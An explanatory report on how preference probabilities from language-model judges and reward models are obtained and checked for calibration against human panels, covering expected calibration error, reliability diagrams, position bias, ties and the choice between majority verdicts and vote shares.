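# Calibration of Language Model Preference Judgements Against Human Panels

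## What does it mean for a preference probability to be calibrated?

Developers of chat models often need to know which of two responses people would prefer. Asking people is slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model instead. Besides picking a response, the model can return a probability, such as a 70% chance that people will prefer the second one. These probabilities are calibrated if they match the frequency of human votes. Over all the pairs for which the model returns 70%, people should prefer the second response in 70% of votes.

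### One pair and ten votes

Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Response A is short and says to boil equal parts of vinegar and water, wait half an hour and rinse. Response B gives the same method, adds citric acid as an alternative and warns against mixing either with bleach. A language model, given the request and both responses, outputs 0.7 for B. Of ten people who read the same texts, six choose B and four choose A.

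The language model here is a judge, a model prompted or trained to indicate the better of two responses. The ten people are the human panel, and 0.6 is the panel's vote share for B. That share estimates the population preference, the probability that a person drawn at random from the target population would prefer B. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) write the population preference as p*(x), where x is the request and its two responses. One person's vote is a random variable Y, which equals 1 if the person prefers B and 0 if not.

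The judge's 0.7 is consistent with six votes out of ten. If the population preference were exactly 0.7, ten random people would split seven to three about 27% of the time and six to four about 20% of the time. Most real panels are smaller. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes two widely used datasets, MultiPref with four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 with three to five. When four annotators each choose one of two responses, the share choosing a given response can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

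A reward model reaches a probability by a different route. Developers train it on human comparisons to give each response a score of its own, and the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability. With a and b as the scores of responses A and B:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5. A lead of 0.85 for B gives 0.70, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

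Now write p(x) for the probability that a judge or reward model gives to response B. It is calibrated if, for every value c that it outputs,

E[Y | p(x) = c] = c

We can check this for c = 0.7 by collecting every pair with an output of 0.7 and averaging the votes, which should give 0.7. This is also the average population preference over those pairs, so the population preference for any single pair can differ from 0.7. For example, the condition would still hold if half of the pairs had a population preference of 0.9 and the other half 0.5.

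The definition comes from work on classifiers, where it has a slightly different meaning. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A photograph of a cat has a correct label. A response pair on which people split 70 to 30 may have none, and the 30 have made no mistake. (Whether a judge should then predict the split or only the majority's choice is a question in its own right.)

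### Agreement, calibration and distribution match

Agreement, calibration and distribution match are easy to confuse. Agreement is the fraction of pairs on which the judge favours the panel's winner. Calibration is the condition above. Distribution match requires the judge's probability to equal the population preference on every pair. Li and colleagues point out that distribution match implies calibration, but not the reverse.

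The table below shows how four invented judges score four invented pairs. The panels are large enough that the vote share equals the population preference. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed vote frequency across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. Here, a group is all the pairs to which the judge gave the same probability.

| | Vote share for B | Flat | Blunt | Coarse | Exact |
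|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Pair 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Pair 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Pair 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Agreement | | no verdicts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean distance from vote share | | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 |

Blunt picks every winner but is badly calibrated. It gives 0.99 to pairs 1 and 2, where B receives 75% of the votes on average. Measured by distance from the vote shares, it does hardly better than Flat, which always outputs 0.5. Coarse picks every winner and is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same output for pair 1, where people nearly all agree, and pair 2, where they are substantially divided. A calibrated judge can also pick the wrong winner on some pairs. A judge that gave 0.65 to pairs 1 and 3 and 0.35 to pairs 2 and 4 would have an ECE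 of zero but pick the wrong winner on pairs 2 and 3.

Flat, which always answers 0.5, has a perfect ECE because evaluators randomise which response appears as A and which as B. B then wins half of all votes on average, however good or bad the responses are. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *Aligning with Human Judgement* when they assume an even human prior for randomly selected pairs. Always answering 0.5 is therefore calibrated but useless. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) notes the same problem in ordinary classifiers, where random guessing on a balanced test set can bring ECE close to zero at very low accuracy. A low ECE is evidence of a useful judge only if the judge can also distinguish pairs where people prefer A from pairs where they prefer B.

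Real measurements also show that the three properties do not always improve together. Li and colleagues measured all three for judges built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. Probabilities taken directly from the model's output agreed with the majority on 81% of pairs and had an ECE of 0.129. Dividing the underlying scores by a single fitted constant changed no verdicts, so agreement stayed at 81%, but ECE fell to 0.083. A version trained to output probabilities came closer to the vote shares than the rescaled one (a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.084) but was slightly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.088. The votes came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, under randomly drawn personas, so these results provide little evidence about how well either judge would match human votes.

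### Why high agreement seemed enough

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the judgements of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of people. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing anonymous models, it agreed with 87% of visitors' non-tied votes. A judge that disagreed with people no more often than they disagreed with each other looked like a fair substitute for them, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) still cites the "over 80%" result when it introduces model judges.

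Agreement rates compare only verdicts, so they treat a preference for B at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) also examined the probabilities in *Trust or Escalate*. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended chat requests, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.217. If all the gaps were due to overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 94%. Jung and colleagues observe that a judge can be as accurate as a single human annotator and still overestimate how often the majority will agree with it.

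Image classifiers had shown the same split between accuracy and calibration years before. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on the same 100 image categories, and the modern network was more accurate but much more overconfident. They attributed this to the training objective, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce its loss further only by raising its confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of networks that were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so a model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is well calibrated.

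### How to read a reliability diagram

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) traces to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The horizontal axis shows the judge's probability for response B, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of human votes that B received, both from 0 to 1. The predictions are sorted by probability into bins, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and each bin is plotted as one point at its average probability and its vote fraction. If the judge is calibrated, the points all lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

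Overconfidence makes the line of points flatter than the diagonal. For example, B might get 75% of the votes on pairs where the judge gives it a probability of 0.9, and 25% where the judge gives it 0.1. Underconfidence makes the line steeper, so B might get 75% of the votes where the judge gives it only 0.6. If the whole line lies above the diagonal, the judge's probabilities for B are too low throughout. Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the response shown first or the one shown second, can cause this.

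Many papers fold the diagram in half by plotting the probability of whichever response the judge favours, so the horizontal axis starts at 0.5. Points below the diagonal then show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The folded version is easier to read, but it can hide position bias. A judge that leans towards the first response, A, is overconfident when it favours A and underconfident when it favours B, and folding averages the two errors.

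Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a reliability diagram in one number. Suppose a judge favours some response at 0.55 on 200 pairs, at 0.75 on 300 and at 0.95 on 500, and people choose the favoured response in 53%, 63% and 77% of votes. The gaps are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.18, and their average over the 1,000 pairs is 0.13. Most of this error comes from the last bin, which holds half the pairs. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions lie behind each point, so a large gap may come from only a few pairs.

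Published diagrams show both overconfidence and underconfidence. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, prompted the open model Qwen3-32B to grade responses and passed the score differences through the logistic function. The resulting probabilities were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.14, but halving every score difference reduced the ECE to 0.03. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew the equivalent plot for Anthropic's reward models. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the ideal curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

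### What depends on the numbers

The difference between a preference probability of 0.6 and one of 0.99 hardly matters for picking the winner of a single pair, but it starts to matter when someone averages the probabilities or bases a decision on their size.

Win rates are the plainest case. Take 100 pairs, on each of which 60% of people prefer the new model's response to the old one's. A judge in perfect agreement with the majority awards the new model all 100, a win rate of 100% where human votes would give 60%. Averaging calibrated probabilities instead of counting verdicts recovers the 60%, provided that the judge is calibrated on this particular model's pairs. (Flat would report 50% for every model.)

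Published win rates depend heavily on the judge. Kargi and Salinas note that on the Arena-Hard leaderboard, Google's Gemini-2.5 has a win rate of 79% under one judge and 49% under another, which moves it from second place to eighth, while the printed margins of error are only about two points. The problem persists with newer judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of systems that human votes separated by at least 0.1. Verdicts from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not match the direction of the human preference on 8 pairs, and verdicts from GPT-6 Luna did not match it on 16. The smaller Haiku 4.5 missed only one.

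Rankings of chat models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula too, with one score per model instead of one per response. Developers report the scores on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. Kargi and Salinas had eight open models judge comparisons among 55 chat models and computed Elo ratings from the verdicts. The resulting order was close to the human one, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but the ratings were off by 45.9 points on average, mostly too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Using calibrated probabilities instead of verdicts cut the error to 17.9 points and barely changed the order. If two models are evenly matched, an error of 46 points in the gap between them predicts a 57 to 43 split of the votes, and an error of 18 points predicts 53 to 47. Someone who only wants to know which model leads could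 ignore the correction, but someone deciding whether the lead justifies a higher price would need it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chat model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model is calibrated, 73% of people should prefer a response that scores one point higher than another, and 88% should prefer one that scores two points higher. Bai and colleagues checked calibration before training for this reason. They limit the claim to people whom their crowdworkers represent well and to scores in the range they had tested, and they found serious failures once training pushed scores far higher.

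Finally, evaluators can use a judge's probabilities to decide when to ask people. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the usual scheme, in which evaluators accept high-confidence verdicts automatically and send low-confidence ones to human review. With a calibrated judge, verdicts at 0.9 or above would agree with people at least 90% of the time on average. Jung and colleagues tested this threshold with GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries, across 1,000 random splits of the data, and agreement reached 90% in only 42% of runs. Their own procedure, which uses 500 human-labelled comparisons to set the thresholds, reached 90% agreement in 91% of runs. However, it left 44% of the comparisons without a verdict, compared with 10% for the 0.9 threshold.

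## How is a preference probability obtained from a language model?

Language models produce text, so obtaining a probability, such as the 0.7 in the kettle example, takes an extra step. Evaluators can take it from the model's internal scores for its next word, ask the model to write it, count verdicts over repeated runs, or calculate it from grades. One judge can return a different number for the same pair under each method, partly because the methods measure different things.

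Suppose that 60% of a large population prefer response B. A well-informed judge could give B a 98% chance of being the majority's choice, and it might pick B in all of twenty runs and forecast that B will get 60% of human votes. All three results would be accurate, but 0.98 is the judge's chance of being right about the winner, 1 is its consistency across runs, and 0.6 is its forecast of human votes. Only the forecast should equal the vote share.

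A forecast of votes also predicts how often people will agree with each other. If two people each independently choose the judge's favourite with probability p, they agree in p² + (1 − p)² of cases, which is 82% when p is 0.9. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the researchers compared the same responses as their judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They agreed with one another on 55% of the comparisons where the judge's probability for its favourite was lowest and on 82% of those where it was highest. The judge's probabilities implied agreement rates of 52% and 82%. This supports reading this judge's output as a forecast, although the raters all worked on one project and may be more alike than members of the public.

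### The tokens "A" and "B"

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. An evaluator can end the prompt just where the letter of the better response should appear, read the logits z_A and z_B, and convert them with the softmax function:

p(B) = e^(z_B) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits in place of scores.

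*Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's paper on training a chat model with feedback from another model, used this method to label pairs of responses for harmlessness. The feedback model received a conversation, a principle for choosing the less harmful response, and the two options. Training on its normalised probabilities (soft labels) gave much better results than training on only the winner of each pair (hard labels). The paper suggests this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and it reports reasonable calibration on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each question had one answer marked as better, so the result supports reading the probability as the chance of being right. Showing that it also matches the split in a divided panel would require separate evidence.

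The softmax includes only the two letter tokens. If the model gives 2% to "B", 1% to "A" and 97% to other tokens, such as the start of "Both responses", the formula still returns 0.67 for B. A more common failure is overconfidence, which Li and colleagues reduced by rescaling the logits. The method also requires access to the logits, so it can't be used with judges that return only text.

### A probability stated in words

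The evaluator can ask the model for the probability directly. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requests a single value between 0.0 and 1.0 with no explanation. A program then extracts the value from the reply. This method needs no formula and works with any judge that can follow the instruction.

The meaning of a stated probability depends on the question. "How confident are you that B is better?" asks for the chance of being right, while "What share of people would prefer B?" asks for a forecast of votes. The wording alone doesn't make the answer accurate. Li and colleagues argue that a probability extracted from a judge designed to give verdicts will generally be uncalibrated, because its training never rewarded matching the population preference. Stated probabilities can also change a great deal when the evaluator changes only the order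 of the responses.

The prompt may ask the model to reason in writing before it answers, which is known as chain-of-thought. In the same experiments, this lowered the calibration error of stated probabilities for both models tested (from 0.118 to 0.087 for Gemma-2-9B, measured against simulated votes).

### Votes over repeated samples

An evaluator can run the judge N times on one pair, with some randomness in its output, and count the k runs that choose B:

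p(B) = k / N

One method is to run the judge N times and take the fraction of verdicts for B, so seven verdicts for B in ten runs give 0.7. Researchers call this self-consistency, and it measures how often the judge agrees with itself. The fraction depends on the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness in the judge's output. At temperature zero, a judge normally repeats the same verdict, so the fraction is 0 or 1 even when people are divided. At temperature one, if the judge answers without reasoning first, the fraction approaches the softmax probability of B as N grows, which can be computed from the logits in a single run.

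Estimates from few runs are noisy. If a judge chooses B in 70% of runs over the long term, the standard error is 0.14 with ten runs and 0.08 with thirty. But more runs only give a better estimate of how often the judge itself chooses B. When Li and colleagues went from ten runs to thirty, the calibration error for Gemma-2-9B fell only from 0.140 to 0.137. Ten runs of one model, unlike ten people, share the same training and so the same mistakes. Some methods therefore add variety. In Simulated Annotators, Jung and colleagues vary the example judgements in the prompt to imitate different annotators, and other researchers pool votes from several models.

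### Reward-model scores

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about people needed for the Bradley–Terry formula to turn a reward model's scores into vote shares. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias for that response, and chooses the response that seems better. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the formula applied to the two true values gives exactly the fraction of annotators who choose each response. The formula's output is then a forecast of votes, but other assumptions give different forecasts from the same scores. If the bias difference follows a standard normal distribution, as in Thurstone's 1927 model, a one-point lead means 84% of votes instead of 73%.

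Giving each response a single score also means that the predictions for some pairs determine the predictions for others. If B scores one point above A and C scores one point above B, then C scores two points above A, so predictions of 73% for B over A and 73% for C over B imply 88% for C over A. A human panel might split differently because people may compare A with C on other grounds.

A reward model's training data also contain little information about any one pair of responses. Each response usually appears in only one comparison, whereas the 130 models in a set of public chatbot comparisons that Sun and colleagues describe averaged over 26,000 comparisons each. The reward model therefore has to infer the vote share for a pair from other, similar pairs.

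The typical failure is that the scores are on the wrong scale. Sun and colleagues argue that improving a chat model requires only ranking responses correctly, so any transformation of the scores that preserves their order is acceptable. Doubling every score preserves the ranking but changes a prediction of 73% to 88%.

### Differences between rubric scores

A prompted judge can also grade responses, for instance from 1 to 10 against a list of criteria. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running model judges, converts the grades s_A and s_B like this:

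p(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s_B − s_A))), with β = 0.3

On a ten-point scale, a lead of one point gives a probability of 0.57, three points give 0.71, and the maximum of nine gives 0.94. If β were 1, three points would already give 0.95. The judge's grades determine which response is ahead, but the confidence of the result depends on β, which the judge doesn't supply. The probability is a forecast of votes only if someone has fitted β to votes, as Kargi and Salinas did for each of their judges.

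The grades can be unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten grades per response from each of 12 judge models, including three trained for judging. A judge's grades for the same response varied between samples. They also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Grades can also contradict verdicts from the same output. Kargi and Salinas found that in 11.6% of the comparisons where a judge declared a winner, the winner had the lower grade.

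Part of the bunching comes from keeping only the most likely grade. Suppose the judge's token probabilities for response B are 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 9, and for response A they are 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 7. The most likely grade, or mode, is 8 for both, so the formula returns 0.5. The mean grade is 8.4 for B and 7.6 for A, so using means instead returns 0.56 in favor of B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean consistently outperformed the mode, whether the judge scored responses one at a time, in pairs or in longer lists. Risk-averse rules, such as those that penalise a response for its chance of a low grade, often improved the results further. Taking the mean requires no extra model calls when the token probabilities are available, but turning two mean grades into a preference probability still requires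 a well-chosen β.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chain-of-thought reasoning often improves a model's answers, but it can make the token probabilities less useful. Wang and colleagues found that it can collapse the spread of the judgement distribution, which often harms performance. If nearly all the probability falls on one grade or letter, the mean and the mode are almost the same, so using the mean helps little.

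When a judge writes a reasoning text r before its verdict, the evaluator reads p(B | r), the probability of "B" given that text. Before reasoning, the judge's probability of choosing B is an average over all the texts it might write. Suppose the judge concludes that B is better in seven texts out of ten, and the token probability of "B" is then 0.99. In the other three it concludes that A is better, and the token probability of "B" is 0.01. The average is about 0.70, but any single run gives 0.99 or 0.01.

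*Constitutional AI* reported this problem in 2022. When the feedback model reasoned first, its text usually stated which option was better, and the resulting labels were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Averaging over several reasoning texts per pair would have produced usable soft labels but required more computation, so the researchers clamped the probabilities instead. Limits of 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for the main results. Without clamping, the chat models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

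Clamping may have helped by shrinking the gaps between reward scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 points between two responses, while a label of 0.6 trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. With smaller gaps, the chat model gains less from an extreme response. But clamping doesn't calibrate the labels, since a pair on which 95% of people agree and a pair on which 65% agree could both receive 0.6. The researchers chose the limits by looking at the trained chat models, not at human vote shares.

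This evidence is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that calibration was better when reasoning came before a stated probability. A judge can write several sentences in favour of B and still state a probability of 0.7, whereas the probability of the letter "B" after the same sentences would probably be close to 1.

### Position bias and the swap test

The swap test measures position bias by running the judge twice on the same pair, with the responses in opposite orders. Symmetry deviation, as Li and colleagues define it, is

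p(B preferred, original order) + p(A preferred, swapped order) − 1

B comes second in the original order, and A comes second after the swap, so the formula adds the probabilities of the second response in each order. For an unbiased judge, these sum to 1 and the deviation is zero. A positive deviation means the judge leans towards the second position, and a negative one means it leans towards the first.

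Suppose the judge gives B 0.9 in the original order and gives A 0.6 after the swap. The deviation is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, a strong lean towards the second position. To combine the runs, both numbers must refer to the same response. A probability of 0.6 for A means 0.4 for B, so the average for B is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. (Averaging 0.9 and 0.6 directly would give 0.75, which mixes up the two responses.)

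Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.71. If position bias adds the same amount to the second response's logit in both orders, averaging the log-odds removes the bias exactly, while the plain average is too close to one half. Wang and colleagues use the plain average of the outputs in both orders.

Position bias can be large. The table gives results from Li and colleagues for two small open models without special training. The mean deviation uses absolute values so that biases in opposite directions don't cancel out.

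| Method | Same verdict in both orders, Gemma-2-9B | Mean deviation, Gemma-2-9B | Same verdict in both orders, Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean deviation, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 73% | 0.22 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Stated probability after reasoning | 81% | 0.17 | 64% | 0.31 |
| Token softmax | 80% | 0.19 | 65% | 0.34 |
| Token softmax, rescaled | 80% | 0.12 | 65% | 0.20 |

Qwen's stated probabilities gave the same verdict in both orders on only half the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. These figures don't depend on the study's simulated votes, because the swap test compares a judge only with itself.

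Rescaling reduced the deviation by a third or more but did not make the verdicts more consistent. It moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and Flat, the hypothetical judge that always answers 0.5, would have a deviation of zero.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the lean without a second run. They replaced the prompt's content with a placeholder such as "N/A", measured which letter the judge favoured, and divided that preference out. The rate of matching verdicts rose from 65% to 74% for Qwen but fell from 80% to 70% for Gemma, so the lean on a placeholder prompt does not reliably predict the lean on real responses.

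Averaging the two orders doesn't remove an error that appears in both. If a judge gives the longer response 0.97 in either order and people prefer it in 70% of votes, the average is still 0.97. Averaging can also produce a misleading 0.5. A judge that gives 0.95 to whichever response comes second averages 0.5 for every pair, which looks like a forecast of a divided panel even where people are unanimous. Evaluators need to keep both original numbers to recognise this. Reward models and rubric judges that grade one response per prompt avoid the problem because they score each response on its own.

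### Ties

People and judges may both find two responses equally good, but a single probability for B cannot represent a tie. If a judge gives 15% to B, 5% to A and 80% to a tie, there are two common ways to convert these into one probability. Dropping the tie gives 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, the expected share for B among people who choose a side. Counting the tie as half a vote for each response gives 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. Either can be calibrated, provided the evaluator treats human ties the same way.

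Kargi and Salinas fitted β only on comparisons where people had chosen a winner, then applied it to all comparisons, including near-ties. As a check, they fitted it again with human ties counted as 0.5. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024) instead predicts the probability that a response wins or ties, because ties are common when both responses come from the same model. This is not a preference probability. If 40% of pairs are ties and the rest are evenly divided, a response wins or ties 70% of the time but wins only 30% of the time.

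The prompt also affects the number of ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* allows the judge to answer "TIE" only if the responses are truly indistinguishable. Rubric judges have no such instruction, and equal grades become a preference probability of 0.5. Rescaling the grades afterwards can't separate them, since equal inputs give equal outputs. When the researchers added response length to the correction, it broke ties, but not in favour of the better response.

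Some ties come from the swap test. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same response won in both orders, and recorded a tie otherwise. The judge in the worked example favoured B at 0.9 and then A at 0.6 after the swap, so the result is a tie under that rule. Averaging the two probabilities for B gives 0.65, which reflects the judge's stronger preference for B.

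## Should the probabilities match the majority verdict or the vote share?

Before testing a judge's probabilities, an evaluator has to decide what to compare them with. In the kettle example, six of ten people chose response B. The evaluator can use the majority verdict, which is B; one of the ten votes drawn at random, which is B 60% of the time; or the vote share for B, which is 0.6.

Random votes average out to the vote share, so scoring a judge against either one favours the same probabilities. A judge that forecasts human votes perfectly can look badly calibrated against majority verdicts, because these don't average out to the vote share.

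### What a majority does to a 70% preference

Suppose 70% of a population prefer B and a judge correctly gives B a probability of 0.7. The majority of a random panel of three picks B with probability 0.784, the sum of the probabilities that all three people pick B (0.7³ = 0.343) and that exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With eleven people, the probability is 0.92.

| Population preference for B | 1 person picks B | Majority of 3 picks B | Majority of 5 picks B | Majority of 11 picks B |
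|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Over many pairs like this one, the judge would look underconfident by 0.08 with panels of three and by 0.22 with panels of eleven, even though the judge and the population are the same. An evaluator who raised the 0.7 to 0.92 to correct for this would overestimate B's win rate among users by 22 percentage points.

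The four invented judges from the first table of this report show how far the choice of target can change the results:

| | Flat | Blunt | Coarse | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against individual votes | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE against majority verdicts | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Exact reproduces every vote share but ties for the worst score against majority verdicts. Blunt, which assigns every pair a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, looks almost perfect by the same measure.

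Measuring calibration against the majority verdict can also hide overconfidence in real judges. Jung and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.217 for GPT-4-turbo against the human majority. Individual people usually agree with a judge less often than majorities do, so they would probably have found more overconfidence against individual votes.

Agreement rates have the same problem. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language model chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable. On average, 65% of people sided with the majority on a pair, so even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with only 65% of single votes. In a fairer comparison, the study removed one person at a time and compared both that person and the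 model with the remaining annotators. The model agreed with them at least as often as the person did in 84% of comparisons.

*Beyond correlation* (2024) attributes much of the apparent match between model judges and human majorities to items with uncertain human labels. If two people disagree about which of two responses is better, even a random third verdict will agree with one of them. The paper therefore recommends reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

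### A dataset with 100 votes per item

Comparing a model with vote shares requires many votes on each item, and few datasets have them. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. In two-thirds of the items, people read a short text and a statement, then decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the rest, they choose which of two events better explains a story.

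The three-way items come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so contested items are much more common than usual. To exclude careless crowdworkers, they required everyone to pass a test on items with near-unanimous answers, made about one in ten later items another such check, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

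The 100 votes overturned the original five-person majority on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For example, one text describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators thought it definitely correct that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new voters chose "neither".

Even with 100 people voting, the majority verdict can change between panels when the vote is close. A second panel of 100 people picked the same winner as the first on 94% of a sample of SNLI items and 86% of a sample of MNLI items. The vote shares were much more stable. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the two panels differed by 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Every language model tested was at least 0.22 away from the human vote shares. The models that picked the most winners were not always the closest to those shares. DistilBERT, a compressed model, had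 the lowest accuracy on both sets but the best score of any model on a second distance measure.

### The perfect forecaster that fails

Baan et al. (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration to the majority makes no sense when people genuinely disagree. They imagine an oracle that outputs the exact share of people choosing each label. Its top label is always the majority's choice, so its accuracy against the majority label is 100%. Its confidence in that label equals the majority's share of the vote, which is below 100% whenever anyone disagrees. ECE counts the gap between accuracy and confidence as error. The oracle could remove this error only by raising its confidence, which would make its probabilities differ from the vote shares.

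They tested this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they trained for the task. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25 and RoBERTa had 0.14, so the standard measure rated the perfect forecaster as worse. (The 0.25 also shows that the average majority on these items was 75%.)

As a replacement, Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model's probabilities f with the vote shares π on each item:

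- Human distribution calibration error (DistCE) is half the sum of the absolute differences between f and π over all labels. With two responses, this is just the distance between the judge's probability and the vote share. In the kettle example it is |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.1.
- Human entropy calibration error (EntCE) is H(f) − H(π), where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. It is negative if the model is more decided than the people are. A judge that gives B 0.3 when 70% of people prefer B has an EntCE of zero, because the measure ignores which response is ahead.
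- Human ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the fraction of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes do. With only two responses, this is the same as agreement with the majority.

DistCE is the only one of the three that tests whether the probabilities match the vote share, but it needs a good estimate of that share for each pair. Suppose 70% of the population prefers one response and only one vote is collected per pair. A judge that answers 0.7 is on average 0.42 away from the vote, while a judge that answers 1 is only 0.30 away. Squaring the distances gives the first judge the better score, 0.21 against 0.30. Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, but that is true only if the population's vote shares are known.

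They then applied temperature scaling, the standard way to reduce expected calibration error (ECE). It divides the model's logits by one fitted constant, and 2.0 worked best here.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, rescaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
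| Mean DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Rescaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to nearly zero (0.03), but its probabilities were still 0.22 away from the vote shares on average, as measured by DistCE, compared with 0.26 before. Rescaling produced fewer very large errors, but it also left fewer items with almost no error, because it pulled confident predictions towards an even split whether or not people were divided. The average EntCE went from −0.26 to 0.12, which means the predictions went from being less evenly split than the votes to being more evenly split. The ECE of 0.03 is a best case, because the researchers chose the rescaling constant using the test items.

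To estimate how small the errors could realistically be, the study used a sample of 20 of the 100 votes on each item as a forecast of the full 100. Two such forecasts had almost identical spreads of errors. The KL divergence between RoBERTa's errors and those of a 20-vote forecast was more than 150 times as large as that between the two 20-vote forecasts, even after rescaling.

These numbers don't transfer to judges of chat responses, because the task was language inference, the items were selected for disagreement and RoBERTa is far weaker than current models. The argument about the oracle still applies, since it depends only on people disagreeing. On the persuasion pairs in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where the average majority was 65%, an oracle that predicted the vote shares exactly would have an ECE of about 0.35 against majority verdicts.

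### ECE with soft labels

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, keeps the familiar form of ECE but replaces the hard labels with probabilities. For response pairs, the calculation is:

soft mean ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average judge probability in bin b − average vote share in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total number of pairs. If every label is 0 or 1, the result is ordinary ECE. If every pair has the same number of votes, the average vote share for a response in a bin equals the fraction of all votes in that bin that favor it, so the soft version equals ordinary ECE over individual votes. Its main benefit for human panels is therefore that evaluators don't have to reduce each panel to a winner first.

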